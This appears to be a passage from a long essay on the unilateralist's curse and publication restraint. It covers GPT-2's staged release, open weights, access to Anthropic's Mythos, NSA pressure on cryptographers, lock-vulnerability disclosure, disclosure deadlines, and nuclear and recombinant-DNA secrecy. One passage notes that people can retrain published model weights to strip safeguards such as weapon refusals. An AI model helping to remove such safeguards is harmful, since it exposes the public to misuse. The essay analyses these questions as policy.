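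Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was talking to Jack Clark, its head of policy, and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark described possible misuse in more detail, using Russian disinformation as an example. Leahy came away taking the harms more seriously but still inclined to publish.

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, then gave Leahy a different argument. Shlegeris thought this model would do little harm. But he argued that someone would eventually build a far more dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be used to delaying a release when they doubted its safety. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break a norm of caution.

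He explained the decision in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still stood by most of what he had written before and thought that perhaps a majority of those who had replied to him supported publication, so a vote among them might well have favored it.

At least one admirer praised the episode as a way of avoiding the unilateralist's curse, and Leahy did share his reasoning before acting, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But he changed his mind because he gave new weight to the precedent he would set, while his estimate of GPT-2's dangers stayed largely the same. The curse is a different reason for restraint, since it suggests that the person who wants to act has overrated the value of doing so.

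The argument from precedent applies whether or not a model is dangerous. A lab could use it to ask students and rivals to wait for as long as it liked, without giving any evidence beyond its own word. OpenAI partly guarded against this by promising to discuss its strategy publicly again after six months.

Leahy's restraint had almost no direct effect, because his copy was weaker than even the small version OpenAI had already published. He learned this before deciding, was tempted to publish anyway, and described his choice as mostly symbolic. Even a good copy might not have stayed rare for long, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If five such groups each had a 30% chance of publishing, the model would have stayed private only 17% of the time, even with Leahy withholding his copy.

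His decision clearly helped OpenAI, whose experiment would have looked foolish if a student had ended it in July. It also helped people like Shlegeris, who cared about later systems. It would have hurt researchers who wanted to study a large model but had no access to one.

### How long the restraint lasted

Rowan Zellers, who led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, thought the main danger was that withholding models would keep defenders from studying them before attackers built better ones. In May 2019 his team announced Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that was trained to write fake news, along with programs for detecting its output. The team still held back the largest version, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues, but Zellers sent it to researchers who emailed him. Shevlane calls this process very insecure, since Zellers checked applicants by searching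 for their names on Google.

In August two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could easily do the same. They had emailed some of its creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they never discussed the release with OpenAI's policy team. Researchers at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September, after consulting a non-profit but not OpenAI. The largest Grover model followed that month, on the grounds that comparable models were already available.

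Commercial interests pushed in the same direction. Google supplied computing power for all of these projects, and one of the Brown students thought it wanted to advertise its chips. The student also said that Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid the attention Leahy had attracted. NVIDIA, a rival chip maker, published code for training even larger models but kept its own trained model private, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity.

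Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious actor had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full GPT-2, and several groups held back larger models at least for a while. The people who didn't follow OpenAI's lead mostly disagreed with it about how to protect the public, much as the agents in the unilateralist's curse model do. They also wanted to publish papers and use their hardware.

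### Was the warning wrong?

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It said it was completing its original plan, although one employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a survey gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output. If one post in a thousand is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post, only about 2% of the posts it flags will be machine-written. This is a problem for Zellers' view that detectors were a sufficient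 defence.

The absence of misuse is weak evidence about the full model, because for most of those nine months the public had access only to smaller versions. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Still, the harm from GPT-2 was probably small. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by 2024 anyone could train a model of its class for around $20, so a longer delay would have gained little.

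None of this shows that more capable models are safe to publish. One would expect a harmless release whether text generators are never dangerous or become dangerous only at a larger scale. Willison quotes Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, as saying that people can foresee harms correctly but have a poor record of predicting when they will come and how severe they will be. Clark considered this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

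Shlegeris's argument holds up better than OpenAI's after the outcome, because it never depended on GPT-2 being dangerous. But a norm built on false alarms may not last, because people who were told to wait for no good reason will be less willing to wait again.

### Leahy and EleutherAI

In July 2020, a year after deciding not to publish his copy, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online group that wanted to make an open reproduction of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. Its members published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. In early 2022 they published GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model.

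EleutherAI defended this policy in a post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed that the method was simple and worked. EleutherAI argued that secrecy would mainly hinder safety researchers, who need access to a model's inner workings to study how it reaches its answers, because well-funded actors could already build their own models. It compared the alarm over language models to "security theatre", since companies can charge for access to a model and claim to have made the world safer.

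However, EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because nobody could know what it might do. A copy of GPT-3 was much safer to release because GPT-3 had already existed for some time without catastrophe.

This is more consistent with Leahy's 2019 decision than it looks. In both years he thought that the current model posed little danger and that future ones might pose a great deal. He had first thought that a norm of delaying releases would best prepare people for those future models, and later came to favor open research. But EleutherAI reached its verdict through discussion among its own members, who had joined to build open models, and this is the same selection effect that makes a vote among willing lab founders unreliable.

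Leahy later moved further toward restraint. According to *Connor Leahy*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry, he led the AI safety company Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of the campaign group ControlAI, where he warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

### The dispute over open weights

Publishing an AI model's weights fits the unilateralist's curse better than most real decisions do. The weights are the parameter values the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a lab publishes them, it can't recall the copies people keep. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, such as a refusal to explain how to make a weapon. If several labs have equally dangerous models, the most optimistic lab therefore decides for everybody, and nobody can catch the mistake at a later stage.

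Although the release is permanent, the difference it makes may last only until somebody else publishes something equivalent. EleutherAI's post cites an OpenAI estimate that the company's lead over copies was about six months at best, which is close to the delay Shevlane found for GPT-2. A lab that withholds weights is usually only delaying access, so the benefit depends on what defenders can do in the meantime.

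The delay gained by withholding a model depends mainly on how much the model costs to train. Restraint by one lab achieves little when a student can copy its model with donated computing power, but restraint can work when only a handful of companies can afford to train one, because few parties have to agree. High training costs therefore strengthen both the case for restriction and the objection that it leaves control with those few companies.

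In 2026, Anthropic made one of the strongest recent arguments for restriction. It wrote that models with powerful cyber capabilities need highly robust safeguards before general release, and that to its knowledge no AI developer had yet built them. If that holds for a model that stays on a company's computers, where staff can watch for misuse, it must hold even more strongly for one that users can alter on their own computers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view, but that does not make the view false.

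On the other side, EleutherAI wants to ensure that the ability to study these models "is not restricted to a handful of companies". Its researcher Stella Biderman told the US Senate that open-source researchers had always been the main source of innovation in AI. Clark warned, in remarks Willison also quotes, that governments rarely hand back power, so whatever people give them today is the least they will hold in future. He had become increasingly at odds with proposals to license AI development or to make large open models harder to release. His position carries some weight because he had tried to talk Leahy out of publishing.

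Innovation and safety research are good reasons to share most models, but they don't justify sharing a model that could do severe harm immediately. EleutherAI concedes this by setting a limit of its own. Giving outside researchers controlled access would address part of its complaint, as long as those researchers are chosen fairly.

### Who was let in to Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software better than most humans. Instead of selling the model to everyone, the company started Project Glasswing, a programme for using it to protect important software. According to Anthropic, the eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical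 software also received access.

Anthropic chose all the organisations that received access. It argued that such capabilities would soon spread to people not committed to using them safely, so defenders needed a head start, and it offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations*, reports that the early users found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though flaws still have to be repaired once they are found.

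The objections came mainly from Europe. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies spoke to POLITICO. Only Germany's agency had opened talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model and considered it a significant advance, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called for rules on disclosure and oversight.

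Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, pointed out that Anthropic would have had binding duties under EU law if it had put the model on the market. By her account, withholding a model for safety can also keep it from the people whose job is to check safety. The Decoder adds that under EU guidelines even internal use sometimes counts as placing a model on the market.

Antena 3 reports in *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* that several American banks received access to Anthropic's Mythos model before European banks did. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, asked for all institutions to have access, both for fair competition and to prevent misuse.

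Most of these critics wanted admission or public oversight, and none is reported to have asked Anthropic to publish the weights. Keeping the group small reduces the risk of a breach. If each organization had a 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach would be 10% for eleven organizations, 39% for fifty and 87% for two hundred. That risk justifies a limit on numbers and strict security checks, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the first places went to large American companies. The most likely explanation is that their software runs on billions of devices, though this explains the choice of Apple and Microsoft better than the choice of a bank.

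In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The expansion counts against the suspicion that the company wanted to limit the advantage to a few organizations, although it still decided who qualified.

### When the government closed the door

Within days, the US government overruled part of that decision. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic disabled access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to an export control directive. Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew the models for all users and that the government faced a lawsuit over the restriction on foreign access.

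After the US order, some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). By 27 June, Anthropic had permission to restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*).

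Both sides of the open-weights dispute can cite this episode. Anthropic could switch off a model that worried the government, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded it. But ENISA, a European public agency that defends against cyberattacks, lost a tool because of a decision in Washington, and it could have kept using the model if it had a downloaded copy. An agency's nationality is a poor guide to whether it will misuse a model or let it leak, so excluding ENISA needs more justification than a general appeal to security.

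OpenAI has also restricted access to the cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. When two companies hold such capabilities, neither can guarantee the defenders' head start on its own, because it ends as soon as any developer makes an equally capable model available to everyone.

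## Appeals to restraint in cryptography and lock security

Long before AI labs restricted their models, the US government asked academics not to publish research on codes, and locksmiths wanted outsiders not to publish what they knew about locks. Both said publication would help people with bad intentions, and both stood to lose something from it. Enough time has passed to compare what they feared with what happened.

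### A letter to the engineers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Until then, governments had controlled most advanced knowledge of codes. In the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones.

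In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference featuring more of it. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that Meyer threatened the IEEE and its authors with prosecution under laws on arms trafficking, atomic secrets and classified information. Journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

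Hellman had already tried shared deliberation, the first remedy for the curse. He had asked NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, but they would not tell him. After the letter, he consulted Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't go to jail for you". Because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, Hellman presented his students' papers himself that October, and the government took no action.

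Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British equivalent of the NSA, had already worked out public-key methods by 1974, but the agency kept the work secret until 1997. Even if Hellman had known this, their silence would have been little evidence of whether publication was wise, because they were not free to publish.

### The secrets Inman could not cite

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn things that endangered American codes. Wallerstein explains that code equipment stays in use for decades. Some machines in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. A published advance could therefore shorten the life of equipment that the government could not quickly replace.

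Inman (1982) argued for restraint in *Classifying Science*, after becoming deputy director of the CIA. When critics said the government had not proved its case, he replied that the reasons for secrecy are often more sensitive than the research itself, and that congressional committees could examine such claims in private. He also noted that academics who objected to government restrictions routinely accepted them from companies protecting trade secrets.

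One episode strongly supports the case for restraint. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a code for banks and businesses, and critics suspected the agency of hiding a weakness in the design. IBM's designers had in fact strengthened DES against a powerful attack that outside researchers did not publish until about 1990. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

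The history of DES also shows why researchers hesitated to trust the agency. In 1979 Inman said it was "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. Later declassified documents, described by Corrigan-Gibbs, show that the NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left an attacker with 1/256 as many to try. The agency knew things it could not disclose, but it also misled the public about what it had done to DES.

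Inman's request also extended beyond cryptography to computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures, all fields where he said publication could do harm. In January 1982 he had warned scientists to expect a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws if they refused voluntary review, according to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994). William Carey, head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, replied alongside Inman's article that Inman's request amounted to open-ended censorship. If cryptography needed special treatment, he wrote, the government should argue for it before Congress.

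### Voluntary review and its results

By then cryptographers were already trying a voluntary system. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel had recommended that authors send papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, and authors could refuse.

An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. If the NSA's two always favoured restriction, a harmless paper would need the votes of all three others. With the errors in the basic model, a paper worth +1 would get all three votes only 60% of the time, whereas five independent judges voting by majority would approve it 97% of the time. The author could still ignore the verdict, so the committee's composition mattered much less.

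George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was the group's only dissenter. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He had reason to worry, since the Patent Office had ordered him to keep one of his inventions secret, with a possible penalty of two years in prison. The order gave no justification, time limit or route of appeal. Officials withdrew it after public protests.

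Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through review by 1982. The NSA raised concerns about two, and the authors and the agency settled both. These figures are good evidence that the system did not stifle the field, though they don't count people who avoided a topic or never submitted a paper. The NSA, however, worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through and do serious damage, which a low rate of dangerous papers would not rule out.

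Cryptography was also unusually easy to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The review system lasted about a decade, then broke down as uses for cryptography multiplied.

The NSA could also influence research less publicly, through grants. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but according to an internal history, it failed to spot the threat in the proposal that led to RSA, a public-key system that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. In 1980 the NSA itself offered to fund further work by two of RSA's inventors. One of them, Leonard Adleman, protested because he feared that his results would be classified. The NSF funded him on condition that, if a result might need classification, he wait up to 60 days for a government review before publishing it. Officials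 could still classify the work after the review.

### What became of the predicted harm

Public cryptography spread anyway. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that foreign users had adopted it more slowly than he expected, so the damage to intelligence was less dramatic than he had feared. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, nevertheless thought the early public-key work had arguably improved foreign cryptography more than anything released since. Both judgements can be right, but outsiders cannot check either because they do not know which messages the NSA failed to read.

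Inman's clearer mistake was to misjudge the benefits of encryption. An agency that intercepts messages will notice how encryption hinders interception long before it notices how encryption helps a bank. In 1977 Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, because the only early buyers he knew of, apart from governments, were drug dealers. He learned only after visiting California that researchers expected businesses to need it for their computers. He later said that if he were deciding again, he would ask how quickly the new systems could protect companies as well as the government.

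Hellman came to distrust his own motives too. He recalled thinking during the dispute, "Forget about what's right." He would never again have so much influence, and he went ahead partly for that reason. He still thinks he would have done most of the same things. But a researcher with a breakthrough has as much interest in publishing as an agency has in secrecy, and deciding on the basis of that interest is unsound even if the decision turns out to be right.

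### Hobbs and the unpickable locks

Disputes about publishing the weaknesses of locks are much older. During the Great Exhibition in London in the summer of 1851, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs took about 25 minutes to open a Chubb detector lock, which was designed to jam when someone tampered with it. He then spent about 51 hours over 16 days opening a lock made by the firm Bramah, which had long offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Bramah disputed the fairness of the test but paid.

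The demonstrations alarmed people who had trusted these locks, and some well-meaning critics feared that open discussion would teach dishonesty. Blaze's *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* quotes at length from an 1853 book that gives Hobbs's answer. Hobbs argued that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than honest people could teach them. He gave the example of the press exposing how London milkmen adulterated their milk. Timid readers feared that this would teach others to do it, but milkmen already knew how, and customers learned to be careful.

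Hobbs's argument depends on criminals already having the knowledge, which he asserted but did not measure. The danger was probably small in his case, because picking the lock took 51 hours and few burglars have that long. Established lockmakers had reputations to protect, but Hobbs also had a commercial interest, because he represented a New York firm that sold competing locks. Chubb later improved its design, and buyers learned that locks advertised as "unpickable" could be picked.

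### Blaze and the master key

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T, applied the methods of codebreaking to master-keyed locks, in which each tenant's key opens one door and the manager's key opens them all. He showed that anyone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could work out the master key. His method finds the master key one position at a time, so a key with five positions and ten possible depths at each takes at most 45 tries, instead of as many as 100,000.

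Blaze (2003) says in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that he quietly circulated the details to locksmiths, police and security specialists before publishing them. After somebody leaked a draft onto the internet, AT&T concluded that secrecy was no longer possible and that a public warning would do more good than harm. This process was much closer to shared deliberation than to a surprise announcement.

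The technique for copying master keys posed a real danger. *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Schwartz, 2003) quotes Marc Weber Tobias, a lock expert who advised police, as saying that "an idiot could do it". Tobias had given the instructions to a 15-year-old, who made a master key. An instructor at the lock company Schlage said he already taught the technique to locksmiths and that it had "been true for 150 years".

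Angry locksmiths wrote to Blaze that everyone knew about the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he treated these complaints as contradictory, but a method can be familiar to every locksmith and still unknown to most thieves. His better argument was that the trade had known about the method for over half a century without warning its customers, who kept buying vulnerable locks when better designs existed.

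Thousands of locksmiths could have published but did not. Someone worried about the curse might take their silence as evidence that publication would harm the public, but locksmiths had other reasons to keep quiet. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, recalled that he and others had worked out a hotel's master key during a trade convention in Las Vegas. He wrote that explaining such a weakness to the management could win a contract to replace every lock. Burglars who knew the method had an even stronger reason not to publish it, so neither group's silence is good evidence that publication would do harm.

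The locksmiths' best argument was cost. A software company can send out a repair over the internet, but someone has to replace locks one at a time, and many owners will never hear the warning. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Cohen (2003) asked whether Blaze had compared the costs of making safer locks or knew how burglars usually broke in. An expensive new lock protects very little if most thieves climb through windows, but whether to buy one is the building owner's decision, and the owner can't make it without knowing about the flaw.

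Blaze later recalled death threats, attempts to publish his home address, and monthly trade magazine editorials denouncing him. After he published a paper on safes, locksmiths complained to his university, which kept him on. He believed that one of his fiercest critics, who had written a book on master keying, was genuinely concerned for the public. Nobody knows how many burglaries resulted from the 2003 paper, because the attack leaves no trace.

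Tobias had found Blaze's technique alarming, but in 2006 he and colleagues showed American audiences another one, lock bumping, in which someone opens a lock by striking a specially cut key. Security Laboratories' *PART I EDITORIAL MEDECO* (2020) describes the locksmiths' association as furious, and argues that consumers have a right to know about weaknesses in the locks they buy.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

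Software researchers had been having the same argument. Many had reported flaws privately to makers who ignored the reports, so they turned to full disclosure, publishing every detail at once to force a repair. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, Schneier connects the two disputes and admits that the case for secrecy is much easier to explain to a layman.

Some disclosures clearly helped attackers. In January 2003, two days after the newspaper report on Blaze's locks, a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw it used, recognized his own published demonstration code as the worm's template. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many users had not installed it, so telling the maker first had not been enough to protect them.

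Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and the finder publishes after a set period even if the repair is not ready. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014.

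Without a disclosure deadline, the maker of a flawed product has a veto over publication, because it can always ask for another month. Its customers bear most of the risk in the meantime. With a deadline, the finder publishes the flaw unless somebody gives a good reason for more time. The finder also commits to the length of the waiting period before discovering a particular flaw, which leaves less room for either side's self-interest to decide the case.

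Microsoft tested Google's disclosure deadline in January 2015, when it asked Google to withhold details of a Windows flaw until a fix came out two days after the deadline. Google published on time. Microsoft objected that this put customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The objection was reasonable, since waiting two more days would have done little harm. The next month, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers that had already scheduled a fix. It also reported that 85% of the first 154 flaws to be fixed had been fixed within 90 days.

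Disclosure deadlines do not eliminate the curse. If five people independently find the same flaw and wait 45, 90, 90, 120 and 180 days, it becomes public on day 45, so the least patient finder decides for everyone. A shared standard for the deadline removes most of that problem. Deadlines also help only when the flaw can be repaired. They work well for software but rather poorly for locks, and they would have done little for the NSA, which could not reverse a foreign government's decision to use better codes.

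### When AI finds the flaws

The 90-day period works well when skilled people find flaws slowly. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview now find them by the thousand, but people still have to check the reports, write repairs and persuade users to install them. Suppose a small team can repair five flaws a week and receives 200 reports on the same day. After 90 days it will have repaired about 64, and the finder must either publish the 136 unrepaired flaws or extend the deadline.

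False reports also take up maintainers' time. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used free program curl, ended its cash rewards for reported flaws after a flood of worthless submissions, many written with AI.

All this suggests longer deadlines, but AI also makes waiting more dangerous, because an attacker may use a model to find the same flaw in the meantime. The table shows the chance of that happening before publication, for two invented rates of rediscovery.

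| Deadline | 1% chance of rediscovery each week | 10% chance each week |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 6% | 49% |
| 90 days | 12% | 74% |
| 180 days | 23% | 93% |

At the lower rate, extending the period from 90 to 180 days adds 11 percentage points of risk, which may be justified if the maker is working hard on a repair. At the higher rate, an attacker will probably know about the flaw within 90 days, and users may be safer with an early warning that tells them to switch off the affected feature without explaining how to attack it.

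A company that asks for more time because AI has produced more reports than it can handle may be telling the truth, or it may have spent too little on repairs, and the finder can't easily tell which. Makers could publish how many reports they have received and how quickly they are fixing the flaws, so that outsiders could judge the request without learning what the flaws are. Volunteers who maintain free software have a stronger claim to an extension than a large company that could hire more engineers. A finder with a capable AI model can help them by sending a tested repair with the report.

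## Appeals to restraint in nuclear and biological research

A disclosure deadline works because somebody can fix the flaw in time. Physicists and biologists have faced similar decisions about work whose harm nobody could have undone. In four well-known cases, a physicist asked his rivals for silence, a government took a magazine to court, a whole field paused its experiments, and one team went ahead despite objections.

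### Szilard and Joliot-Curie

Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that this could lead to a Nazi bomb. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Weart reconstructs Szilard's attempt to keep the next results secret.

Only two groups were then running the experiment that would show whether the danger was real: one at Columbia University that included Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. When Szilard first asked for secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Edward Teller asked again in March, after Columbia had found the result Szilard feared. Fermi's response this time fit the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." He still thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said "this is a democracy," agreed to abide by the majority, and asked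 the journal to hold the papers.

Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to protect their claims to have been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, as did Niels Bohr and a group in Washington.

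Joliot-Curie refused in April. He believed in open science, and his team expected useful nuclear power long before any bomb. If rivals published first, the team could lose the money it needed to develop that power. The French also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany.

The French had also been poorly informed. Szilard's first letter, in February, said he would cable if physicists in New York agreed on secrecy, and for weeks no cable came. Fermi wrote to Paris two days after Szilard without mentioning secrecy. As far as the French knew, two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the whole scheme. A mistaken news release also led them to believe that Americans had already announced their main finding. Joliot-Curie did not know that most of his peers had in effect voted against him.

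Better letters might have persuaded him, but the scheme would have remained fragile because it needed every laboratory to keep quiet. If ten laboratories each had a 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten would was only about 60%.

Weart thinks the French decision mattered a great deal, and he calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous. The team's next paper, published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and officially supported research followed. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

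That may be too strong. Germany never built a bomb, and Columbia had independently made much the same discovery, so other laboratories could have made it too. Bostrom and colleagues trace the British bomb project instead to the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed the danger in 1939 and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. If the British project had more than one origin, silence in Paris would probably have delayed it without preventing it.

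Secrecy may have had a larger effect in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper of his own, and Columbia's George Pegram persuaded a furious Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that one route to a reactor was practical. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on that route. Weart thinks publication could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Germany would still have needed an enormous industrial effort, but this is the best evidence in any of the four cases that secrecy kept something useful from a dangerous rival.

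In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published a sensitive result because they had not seen its connection with fission. The resulting protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a committee that reviewed papers before publication. He promised authors that their papers would eventually appear in print with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

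Germany's opponents had the most to gain from secrecy. Columbia would also have benefited, because it was competing with a team that had published first. Szilard had patented his early ideas in Britain, and colleagues there thought he wanted money. But he recognized that secrecy would hurt young physicists most, since they had not yet made their names, and he suggested compensating them. His 1939 scheme had no end date, and only physicists had a say in it.

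### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by the freelance journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff thought that nuclear secrecy allowed a small elite to make weapons policy without public scrutiny. They accepted that the article might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the risk was worth taking.

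Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* reports that the US government invoked the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 against the magazine *The Progressive* over Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The government claimed that publication would irreparably harm national security and help foreign powers that wanted the weapon. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, officials offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, but the magazine refused. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, said he was incredulous that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily have uncovered such an important secret.

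Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and scheduled a fuller hearing for a week later, according to the opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. According to EBSCO's summary of the case, experts on both sides agreed that Morland's information was accurate. Government witnesses thought it could help someone build a bomb, while defence witnesses replied that scientists already knew it and anyone could find it in public sources. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a news report from that month, describes Warren's last-minute plea for voluntary censorship. When the plea failed, he granted a preliminary injunction.

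Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes Warren's reasoning that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Such a mistake could certainly have done more harm than wrongly banning the article. But the size of the possible harm can't settle such a case alone, because a judge could use it to ban any article with the slightest connection to the bomb. Warren also needed to know how much difference this article would make, and the experts disagreed about that.

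While the injunction was under appeal, other publications printed their own accounts, and the government dropped the case. Morland's article appeared in November 1979, about eight months after the first order. According to Macmillan, none of the published articles explained precisely how to design a weapon. Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded* reports that independent experts found no secret in Morland's article.

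Outsiders can't easily tell whether the article helped anyone, since a government building a bomb would not announce what it had read. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of unilateral action but think it may be too soon to judge the result. If a freelance writer could work out the idea from public sources, a government's physicists could probably have done so too. The lawsuit may even have helped such physicists, because it showed publicly that the US government thought Morland's account was worth suppressing.

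People could also disagree about who Morland's peers were. Bostrom and colleagues mention four governments that were thought to know the secret and had each decided not to reveal it. Their silence is poor evidence that publication would harm the world, because each had a selfish reason to keep the weapon from others. Journalists and scientists who could have pieced the idea together are a better comparison, but nobody knows how many had done so and kept quiet.

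The magazine's silence would have served the American government's aim of keeping the bomb to fewer countries, which most people would welcome, but it would also have spared the government criticism of its own secrecy. The injunction had no fixed end, but the magazine could present witnesses and appeal, which gave it far better ways to object than Szilard's colleagues had.

### The pause before Asilomar

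Biologists restrained their own research without a court's involvement. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from a tumour virus into a common bacterium. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object that the result might be dangerous. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, writes that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

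By 1974 several laboratories could recombine DNA, or join genetic material from different organisms. That July, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everybody observed the pause.

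About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume recombinant DNA research, with stricter safety rules for experiments estimated to be riskier, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into official guidelines in 1976. Berg and Singer (1995), who had helped to organize the meeting, reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had since carried out millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that officials had gradually relaxed the rules until most such experiments were unregulated.

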